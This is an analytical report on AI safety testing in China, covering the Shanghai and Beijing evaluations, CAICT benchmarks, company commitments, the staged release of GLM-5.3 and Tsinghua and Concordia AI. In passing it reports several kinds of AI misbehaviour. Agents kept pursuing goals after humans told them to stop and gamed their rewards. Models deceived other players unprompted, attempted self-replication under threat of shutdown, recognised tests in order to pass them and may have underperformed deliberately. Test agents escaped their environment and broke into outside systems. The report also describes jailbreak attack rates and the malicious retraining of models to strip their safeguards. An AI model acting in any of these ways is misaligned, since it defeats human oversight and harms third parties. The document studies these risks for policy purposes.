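| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line | Models solve easy and medium challenges but fail long or complex ones |
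| Biological and chemical misuse | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | No new tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models are much more persuasive |
| Strategic deception | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data can make a model broadly dishonest |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line | Agents can pick up unsafe habits from their memory and tools |
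| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | New test with limited resources and a threat of shutdown |
| Collusion between agents | No zone among the headline results | No new tests |

The biggest gap is in biology and chemistry. In 2025 the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said it needed more detailed work on how an attacker might use them. Seven months later it had updated the other main areas but not this one, so a government worried about AI-assisted biological weapons would learn little from the update. The laboratory may have had good reasons for the omission, since such tests need specialists and publishing the details can be dangerous.

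The update covered 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones, including Alibaba's Qwen3-max, Moonshot's Kimi K2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The list did not include the Shanghai laboratory's own Intern models or DeepSeek, although the accompanying text named DeepSeek among the model families covered.

On cyber offence, Liu and colleagues expanded PACEbench to 32 environments, including 17 complex new scenarios. They also reported that models that reasoned better in general tended to be better attackers in the capture-the-flag challenges. The agents often succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, and when something went wrong, they struggled to find the error or change their approach. This may partly reflect the software around the models. A better agent program could give the same model more useful feedback, so a failed attack is weaker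 evidence of a model's ability than a successful one.

In its work on deception, the team found that fine-tuning a model on data in which 1–5% of the examples were flawed was enough to make it dishonest, even on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of flawed examples helped only slightly. Developers could act on this finding by checking their training data more carefully.

The experiments on "uncontrolled AI R&D" match their title less closely. In the update, the researchers mostly studied agents that change as they accumulate memories and make new tools, rather than whether AI can speed up its own development. Some agents learned to game their rewards or reused unsafe tools, and explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The team also watched OpenClaw agents interact on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the interaction did not necessarily make them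 less safe. These results are useful for understanding agents, but they don't show how close AI is to automating AI research.

The update focused more on remedies than the first assessment did. For cyber risks, the researchers had one AI system attack a program and another repair it over repeated rounds, and reported that this improved the repairs. They also trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62.36%. That experiment measured how well one model could persuade another, and people may respond differently.

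Liu and colleagues say their work follows the "AI-45° Law", the laboratory's name for the goal of advancing safety and capability together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. The assessments include no common scale for checking whether the two are in balance.

### ForesightSafety Bench

Beijing-AISI's researchers thought that existing tests, including the Shanghai assessment, paid too little attention to risks that had not yet appeared. ForesightSafety Bench therefore covers 94 kinds of risk in 20 groups. Seven groups cover "fundamental" risks, such as privacy, hate speech and risky behaviour by agents. Five deal with robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment and catastrophic risks, and the other eight cover the use of AI in particular sectors, such as health care and finance.

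Because the benchmark is so broad, much of it has little to do with frontier risk. Thirty of its 94 categories are about ordinary harmful content. One of these combines terrorism with help that bears on national security, which shows how much *anquan* can cover. The loss-of-control tests are more distinctive and examine whether a model accepts interruption, whether it behaves well without supervision, and whether it tries to copy itself.

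Tong and colleagues tested 22 models from families including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen. They asked the questions directly and then again with five jailbreak methods, which reword or disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards. They mainly measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced unsafe output.

Claude models ranked safest among 18 of the models, with DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. Gemini and Llama models were less consistent under attack. Llama models looked safe when the researchers asked directly, but jailbreaks raised the success rate of attacks on them several-fold or more. Some Claude models did slightly better under attack than without it.

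Nearly all the models did well on tests of ordinary content and on sector-specific tests. They did much worse on tests involving agents, science, robots, social behaviour and catastrophic risks. Some agents kept pursuing their goal after a human told them to stop. In social games, some models deceived other players without being told to. The researchers suggest that companies have trained their models heavily on familiar kinds of harmful questions and much less on these newer situations.

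They also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, and found Speciale less safe on several measures. They argue from this that greater reasoning ability often makes models less safe. One pair of models is weak evidence for such a general claim, because DeepSeek may have given Speciale less safety training. The Shanghai results are consistent with the claim, however, since the models that reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication in 2025 were reasoning models.

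A model can also rank well on this benchmark and still be dangerous. Many of the tests measure whether a model refuses or behaves badly, whereas the Shanghai cyber tests measure what it can do. A capable model that refuses to help would do well on the first kind of test, but if its weights are public, someone can train the refusals away and the capability will remain.

### How good are the tests?

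Both institutes publish enough for outsiders to judge much of the work. Beijing-AISI has put its benchmark on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so other researchers can run the same questions. The Shanghai reports name the exact model versions and the date testing ended, and anyone can use CyBench. But developers can train on public questions, which inflates later scores.

Independent repetition is harder to find. Zhou's web page at Tsinghua credits the 2025 assessment to Chen, Lu and colleagues at the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, and says international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but doesn't name them. Even if that is right, those institutions may not have run the same tests and got the same results. The Shanghai and Beijing findings on reasoning models agree, which is some reassurance, but the two groups used different tests.

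The age of the results is a more serious weakness. The Shanghai team stopped testing on 31 January 2026, and Chinese and American companies have released much stronger models since, so the cyber results are not a reliable guide to current models. The team cited an estimate that the length of task an AI agent could complete was doubling about every seven months. Even at that pace, it would have almost tripled by December. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform uses different measures from the laboratory's, so this doesn't show that the same models would have crossed a yellow line in the laboratory's tests.

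Some testing in China is more up to date, such as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers a recent DeepSeek model. DeepSeek paid for the work but agreed to the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. That arrangement gives an outside group a reason to test a current model in detail, though the company still chooses whether to commission the test.

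Models' growing ability to recognise tests is a problem in China too. Chinese models once hardly ever did so, but Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that they had nearly caught up with American ones within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. This matters most for tests of deception or obedience, where a model that recognises the test can behave well just to pass it. In tests of capability, such as breaking into a server, success shows that the model has the skill whatever it believed about the situation, but a model that fails may have underperformed deliberately, so the Shanghai laboratory also tests for this.

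The Chinese institutes' main disadvantage compared with the UK AI Security Institute is that they have less access to unreleased models. Leading American developers let the British institute test some models before release, when the developers can still act on the results. The 13 models the Shanghai team tested were already available to customers or the public. The British institute can also draw on government specialists in cyber security and weapons, and is better placed to study biological risks that researchers cannot discuss openly.

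The British and Shanghai researchers differ less in their methods than in their access. Both put agents in sealed-off computer systems and measure how far the agents get with an attack. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but withholds many details of its most sensitive tests, so its conclusions aren't always easier for outsiders to check than those from Shanghai.

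Closing the gap will take computing power as well as better methods, because testing an agent on long tasks requires a lot of computation. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin includes safety evaluation among the activities that suffer from China's limited access to leading AI chips. A laboratory short of chips has to choose between training models, testing them and serving users.

### How much research does China produce?

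These institutes account for only part of China's technical safety research. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In the six months before Concordia's 2024 survey, the average was nearly 15 a month. The first two figures are for single months and the third is an average, but the growth is too large to be explained by that difference.

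The number has other limitations. In 2024, Concordia AI counted only papers and preprints that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or AI for science, which left out safety research on smaller models. AI research overall has also grown rapidly, so an increase in safety papers doesn't necessarily mean that safety has a larger share of researchers' attention. Each paper also counts equally, whether it reports a careful experiment or a minor variation on a known jailbreak.

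Concordia AI's 2024 survey contained some evidence of research quality. It listed 11 key research groups, including the Shanghai laboratory, though most were at universities. To qualify, a group needed a senior researcher with at least three relevant papers. Eight of the 11 had a senior researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who was among the most cited 2% in their field. But those honours were for past work in general, and many had little to do with safety.

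The subjects of the papers have also changed. In 2024 more papers were about alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, than about any other subject. Few were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly because interpretability researchers often used models too small for Concordia AI to include their papers in its count. By 2026 the newsletter featured Chinese papers on interpretability, agent security and AI for science, for example in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI has also noted Chinese work on more realistic benchmarks.

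The sources of funding for this work are less clear. EconoTimes notes that funding figures specific to safety are lacking and that research groups are concentrated at universities. Many researchers there can publish on safety for a few years and then move to another subject, so the number of papers is a poor measure of how many specialists China could call on for a long negotiation.

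## What does CAICT test, and what do the AI companies disclose?

The Shanghai and Beijing institutes test models from the outside, usually after their public release. CAICT, the testing body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), works more closely with developers, who register with it for testing and sign safety commitments that it helps to organise. But the testing is voluntary, CAICT usually does not name the models in its results, and it has published little about the most serious risks. Developers know far more about their own models, but most disclose little of it.

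### How CAICT reaches the companies

CAICT works with companies mainly through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed industry body. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, thinks this link is one reason CAICT has kept its tests going while other Chinese testing projects have published few updates.

The people involved also overlap with the government. Four people from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote a CAICT report on AI governance, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of the AI safety working group at the standards committee TC260, so a company that deals with CAICT is dealing with people who may later help write the standards it has to meet.

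The alliance can move quickly when a product worries officials. When the agent program OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the alliance focused on the cloud companies hosting it, testing their security and collecting good practices. AI Safety in China reported that the alliance had already persuaded 13 companies to sign commitments on AI agent safety that February. CAICT itself worked with researchers from two universities to disclose and patch a flaw in OpenClaw.

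### The 2025 tests of coding models

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for AI models, in April 2024. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. It included some unusual subjects, such as whether a model showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity".

The results CAICT published in 2025 were narrower. In one set of tests, on hallucination, all 15 models made things up more than 10% of the time. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk to little more than this, but later found he had missed a detailed set of tests on models that write software.

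Those tests covered 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT looked for accidents, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what a piece of code does.

Writing code from a description was the most dangerous of the three. Concordia AI reported that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When the testers used advanced techniques to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes 53.7% of the time. Overall, CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

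These figures measure how easily a layperson could get a model to help with an attack, but not how much that help added to what the person could already do with a search engine. Like much of the Beijing institute's benchmark, these tests measure a model's safeguards more than its abilities.

CAICT did not need the companies' permission for these tests because anyone could download the models. It still published most of the results without naming the models, so a business choosing between Qwen and DeepSeek could learn that some of the 15 models were dangerous but not which ones.

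CAICT's other findings from the period show how mixed its idea of safety is. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before answering and found that 6% of the reasoning processes involved "sensitive" categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. This fits the Beijing and Shanghai findings that reasoning models can be less safe, although it again concerns a single model.

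### Why CAICT ranks loss of control low

CAICT published the full coding results in November 2025 as part of a 58-page report on AI safety. In the same report, it proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Serious risks already visible in current systems (no examples given) | Severe and likely |
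| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | Loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Little harm possible so far |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. CAICT did not dismiss the risk of losing control of it, and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

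A body with limited staff can reasonably deal with present harms first. But this method moves loss of control up the list only once it has become likely and the technology has matured, when it may be too late to start developing tests. The ranking also depends heavily on a forecast, since someone who expected AGI within a few years could use the same three criteria and put loss of control near the top.

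Some of CAICT's evidence on the subject was weak. It cited a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language as an example of AI developing self-awareness, but programs routinely exchange data in formats people can't read without anyone taking this as a sign of awareness.

The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed such risks in public. CAICT did acknowledge that foreign evaluators tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

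### Version 2.0 and the 2026 testing round

Less than three months later, CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, has a new section on frontier safety that also covers self-awareness, deception and misuse in dangerous fields. Other new sections cover AI agents and particular industries, such as energy and finance.

CAICT has been slower to run these tests than to announce them. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that CAICT had not made clear when it would run the rest.

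In the 2026 round, companies register, CAICT tests their products in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests fall into five categories, and ChinAI gives an example of each:

| Category | Example of a test |
| --- | --- |
| Internal safety of AI | Safety of models that write code |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing large models |
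| AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| Using AI for security | Automated security testing by agents |
| AI infrastructure | How autonomously AI writes code |

Most of these examples concern products that companies might sell to businesses or consumers. A certificate for a smartphone assistant may be useful to a phone maker, but it does not indicate whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

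Companies that take part can earn a certificate from a body under MIIT to show customers and officials, and testing may reveal faults they can fix before somebody exploits them. They have risked little, because CAICT has usually published results without naming companies. This anonymity makes it easier to recruit companies but removes much of the pressure on those that do badly. Companies also choose whether to register, so the products tested may be safer than those that are not.

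### What the companies promised

Developers have access to their models before anyone else and the computing power to test them at length, but they can keep the results to themselves. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up under the alliance. They promised to do more of this testing and to be more open about it.

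According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies made six promises:

- to give resources to dedicated safety teams
- to test models rigorously, including by red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers
- to protect data better
- to make software and hardware infrastructure more secure
- to be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- to advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

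CAICT then asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples. The aim was to collect good practice for the whole industry. The companies could choose how much to disclose.

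The alliance updated the commitments in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Signatories also promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests this may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed the second. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that others, notably DeepSeek, did not sign the second version.

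In a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could replicate themselves or carry out cyber attacks, but did not release the results. It later disclosed more about V4 Pro, which it paid Concordia AI to assess.

The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding than the alliance's. Twenty companies signed them, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. The alliance's commitments put much less emphasis on thresholds. A company could meet the alliance's commitments by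 testing a model thoroughly, finding a serious danger and releasing the model anyway after some fixes.

Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese companies had published the framework they promised at Seoul. In total, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

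Some Western governments, unlike China's, have begun to make publication compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to do something similar, and to require evaluations for catastrophic risk. They argue that this would suit China's emergency system, under which organisations are already asked to prepare for disasters and watch for early signs of them.

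### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights, the trained parameters that let others run the model, for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No law required the delay. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

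Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, but wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw, GLM-5.3 completed 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. The best American model in the comparison completed 293. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the leading American models.

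The partners also found real flaws, a total of 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). The partners it named included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech, but not CAICT or the state-backed safety institutes.

Z.AI released the weights on 28 August. It had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around these safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model.

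The licence does little to change this. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it requires a security review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This requirement is unlikely to apply to a criminal gang.

It is harder to say whether the release was a mistake. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but his argument does not depend on his motives. But defenders can use open models for work that safeguards on closed models block. OpenAI's own test agents escaped from their environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping. DeepLearning.AI's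 *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also suggested that the alarm about open models might be greater than the threat.

The two weeks gave the partners time to find flaws, but software companies often need longer to fix them and get customers to install the fixes. Z.AI's model card gives detailed scores for coding and hacking but none from the two weeks of safety evaluation. Outsiders can see how capable the model is, but not what Z.AI learned about its safeguards or what result would have made it wait longer.

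### A framework for open-weight models

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework. It is the most detailed Chinese guidance so far on when to release the weights of a powerful model. It adapts the thresholds and coloured zones of the Shanghai laboratory's framework.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should reach a danger threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have removed them themselves. The developer should therefore judge the model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it.

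To find out what that version could do, the developer has to attack its own model, for example by training a copy on malicious examples and testing whether the copy is better at planning a cyber attack. Tse and colleagues consider this necessary before an open release, and say auditors need full access to the model's weights and internal workings. They also recommend comparing the model with tools people can already get, since a model that offers no new capabilities adds little risk.

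Under this change, a model falls in the green zone only if its risks would be broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining. If it falls in the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first. Tse and colleagues also consider how well society can withstand the harm, which the Shanghai framework's original method did not. A model that is acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences may therefore be unacceptable in one without them.

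They acknowledge that the available safeguards are weak. In one case they cite, training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples undid a leading method for making it "forget" dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to have a longer-lasting effect, because a model can't easily recover what it never learned. But users can still supply the missing information in their prompts, and researchers don't yet know which material to remove.

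Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they say they will add it if the evidence changes. Their reasoning is debatable. If a model began to act against its users' wishes, a company could shut down a closed model on its own servers, but nobody could recall every copy of an open one. Tse and colleagues make the same point about misuse.

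Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't assign it to a zone in their framework. Z.AI employees contributed to the framework, so the company was partly describing its own conduct as good practice. Outsiders can now hold Z.AI to the framework's standard. If the company trained a malicious version of GLM-5.3 to see how dangerous it could become, the model card does not give the result. The framework is general guidance for developers, so it doesn't commit Z.AI to stopping at any particular threshold, which the company promised to do at Seoul.

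Other companies are also putting more effort into safety. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyber attacks. A dedicated safety team was the first commitment that ByteDance and the other signatories made in 2024. It is not yet clear whether ByteDance's department can delay a product that the rest of the company wants to release.

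### Who can test a model before release?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the clearest power to do so, but the assessments it requires before launch mainly cover content, discrimination, fair commercial conduct and individual rights.

Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that the system relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reporting to the government.

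CAICT has the contacts and some of the expertise to test models before release, but there is no publicly known arrangement for leading developers to regularly give it unreleased models. Its 2026 testing round would be a poor substitute, because it ran only in June and July and companies release models at other times. Z.AI, for example, announced GLM-5.3 two weeks after the round ended. CAICT's request for details about safety teams and test data is the closest known thing to an inspection of companies' internal work, and any companies that provided those details did so voluntarily.

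Open weights partly make up for this. Any institute with enough computing power can examine an open model in far more depth than a closed one. Foreign governments do this too. In July 2026, for example, the American and British AI institutes jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. But once a model is available to everyone, people can only use tests to learn what they need to defend themselves against.

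Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI, run jointly by industry, safety experts and regulators. They would limit the spread of the most capable models according to the harm malicious users could do with them. In their paper, which AI Safety in China covered a few months before GLM-5.3 appeared, they wrote that open models did not yet urgently need regulation but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

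## What do the Tsinghua centres and Concordia AI do?

Three bodies at Tsinghua University in Beijing work on severe AI risk, and foreigners easily confuse them. The Institute for AI International Governance studies policy, the Center for International Security and Strategy works on diplomacy and security, and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences does computer science. Concordia AI, the social enterprise that wrote risk frameworks with the Shanghai laboratory and Z.AI, advises Chinese companies and explains Chinese policy to foreigners. It also runs a public platform that tracks how dangerous leading models are, and the results have become much more worrying since 2025.

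### Three bodies at one university

Tsinghua trains much of China's technical elite. American educators influenced its founding, and it has dealt with foreign universities ever since. Its professors have good access to officials, but Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national goals.

Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance recommends rules for China, analyses what other governments are doing and holds international conferences. Xue, a policy scholar rather than a computer scientist, has several routes to officials besides the State Council and the foreign ministry. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, an expert committee he chaired for the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

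He also advises the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation. The World Internet Conference (2026) listed him as attending a March meeting where Zeng Yi presented the outline of a new report on frontier AI risk. Concordia AI has noted that the conference is close to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so an earlier report of this kind could shape the regulator's views. This gives Xue an indirect route to the CAC, though he is still several steps away from the officials who write the rules.

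The Center for International Security and Strategy has more expertise in foreign policy than in how AI models work. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, was a vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. The deputy director, Xiao Qian, called for incident channels with the United States in May 2026, and Sun Chenghao, a fellow, specialises in American foreign policy. The centre publishes commentary and has spent years discussing AI and national security with American think tanks. Its best route to officials is presumably through Fu's former ministry.

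Andrew Yao runs the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on the theory of computation. The institute is best known for the "Yao Class", an undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Yao is also dean of Tsinghua's new school of AI and leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a separate research body that foreigners may not associate with him.

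Yao's Tsinghua team develops safety benchmarks and ways to automate the evaluation of frontier models. He presented its progress at a July 2026 event where his deputy, Xu Wei, spoke about benchmarking, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). All three Tsinghua bodies co-hosted the event, which helps explain why visitors confuse them.

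Yao's standing with the leadership comes from his science. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his work. The letter makes it easier for Yao to be heard, but it isn't evidence that Xi has taken his advice on AI risk.

### What their leaders say about severe risk

Yao has given the starkest warnings. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", whether because of the nature of the machines or because of malicious people. The conference is China's most prominent AI event, which is some evidence that he wasn't speaking only to please Western colleagues, although many foreigners were there too.

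Two years later, Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people lose the habit of thinking for themselves. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, he called for open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat. CAICT's anonymous results fall well short of what he called for.

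Xue shares much of Yao's concern. In a 2024 article in the journal *Science*, the two and their co-authors warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. Xue was also the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, the economic term for something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. If one country finds a reliable way to control advanced models and shares it, everybody is safer, but each country is tempted to leave the work to others. The idea suits methods for catching deceptive models, which are fairly safe to publish, better than detailed tests of a model's skill with pathogens, which could help an attacker.

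Fu puts more weight on relations between governments. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, she warned that AI could beat humankind if countries faced it separately, according to Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025). Zhao reported in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* that Fu wanted China and the United States to work together but saw little chance of it. She put much of the blame on American efforts to hold back Chinese technology. Fu (2025) complained in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that some countries were trying to shut down platforms for collaboration just when the world needed them.

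This is close to the Chinese government's position, so it is weaker evidence of Fu's private views than Yao's talk of elimination is of Yao's. It may still describe the problem accurately.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

In Paris, Fu had a prickly exchange on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reported that she thanked him for the "very, very long" report, which ran to about 400 pages in Chinese and which she had not finished.

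Fu and Bengio disagreed about whether companies should release their models openly, a few weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model that way. Fu acknowledged that openness carries risks, but argued that it helps people find and fix weaknesses quickly and fits the Chinese belief that AI should benefit the people. She was more worried about large companies whose models are completely opaque. Bengio answered that bad actors could misuse open models, but conceded that openness made problems easier to identify. This account comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, so it may favour her side.

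Fu was right that outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. But if they find a weakness, fixing it does not fix the copies that attackers have already downloaded. Most Chinese models that people call open-source also come without their training data, which limits what outsiders can learn about why a model behaves as it does.

Some Chinese thinking has since moved towards Bengio's concern. Fu's argument about finding weaknesses would carry little weight under the open-weight framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI if a skilled team could easily turn a model into a tool for attacks.

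### Beyond Tsinghua

Fudan University in Shanghai also does such work through its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which published an analysis of the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. The analysis, *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), sorted American opinion into those who want talks only alongside maximum pressure on China, those who want to manage specific shared risks, and those who see the current calm as a chance for each side to build up its strength. It argued that talks between the two countries should deal with crises, military AI and misuse, and left the wider rules to multilateral bodies. Two months later the centre released a report on the risks and ethics of artificial superintelligence, written by a team led by a philosopher.

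### Who runs Concordia AI?

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI in 2020 and is still its chief executive. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025). The organisation has offices in Beijing and Singapore.

Tse has official or semi-official advisory posts in China as well as many foreign connections. He is an affiliate of GovAI, a British research centre. Its profile of him, *Brian Tse*, lists him as a governance adviser to the World AI Conference and an expert for a think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for scientific societies. He is also an expert member of the safety committee of the industry alliance through which CAICT reaches AI companies, so he has some access to the people who organise the companies' safety commitments, although he cannot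 enforce those commitments.

Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager, handles much of the international work, including unofficial dialogues and contacts with the United Nations. She previously worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of US-China relations, according to *Kwan Yee Ng* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative).

Most profiles call Concordia AI a social enterprise, while Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a startup. Both descriptions can be true, since Chinese law has no separate legal form for social enterprises, which usually register as ordinary companies or non-profit organisations. The label "social enterprise" suggests that Concordia AI puts a social aim ahead of profit, but it doesn't specify the organisation's legal form, who owns it or what would happen to a surplus.

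The profiles of Tse and Ng on partners' websites don't mention who funds the organisation either. Some money comes from developers, as DeepSeek paid for the assessment of V4 Pro. Concordia AI also scores DeepSeek's models on its public platform, so a paying customer has an interest in those scores. DeepSeek had no veto over the paid assessment, which reduces this problem, but Concordia AI still has an incentive to keep a customer.

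### An interpreter in both directions

Foreigners know Concordia AI mostly through its newsletter, AI Safety in China. A typical item covers a Chinese document's background, content and likely implications. For instance, when regulators finished their rules on AI companions, the newsletter reported that they had completely banned virtual partners and family members for minors, but had dropped requirements that would have been hard for companies to meet at scale. It concluded that the government still wanted the industry to grow, which a reader who saw only a translation of the ban could easily have missed.

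The organisation also publishes longer surveys, including a 107-slide report on AI safety in China in 2024. In July 2026 it released a new edition of the report with an interactive website.

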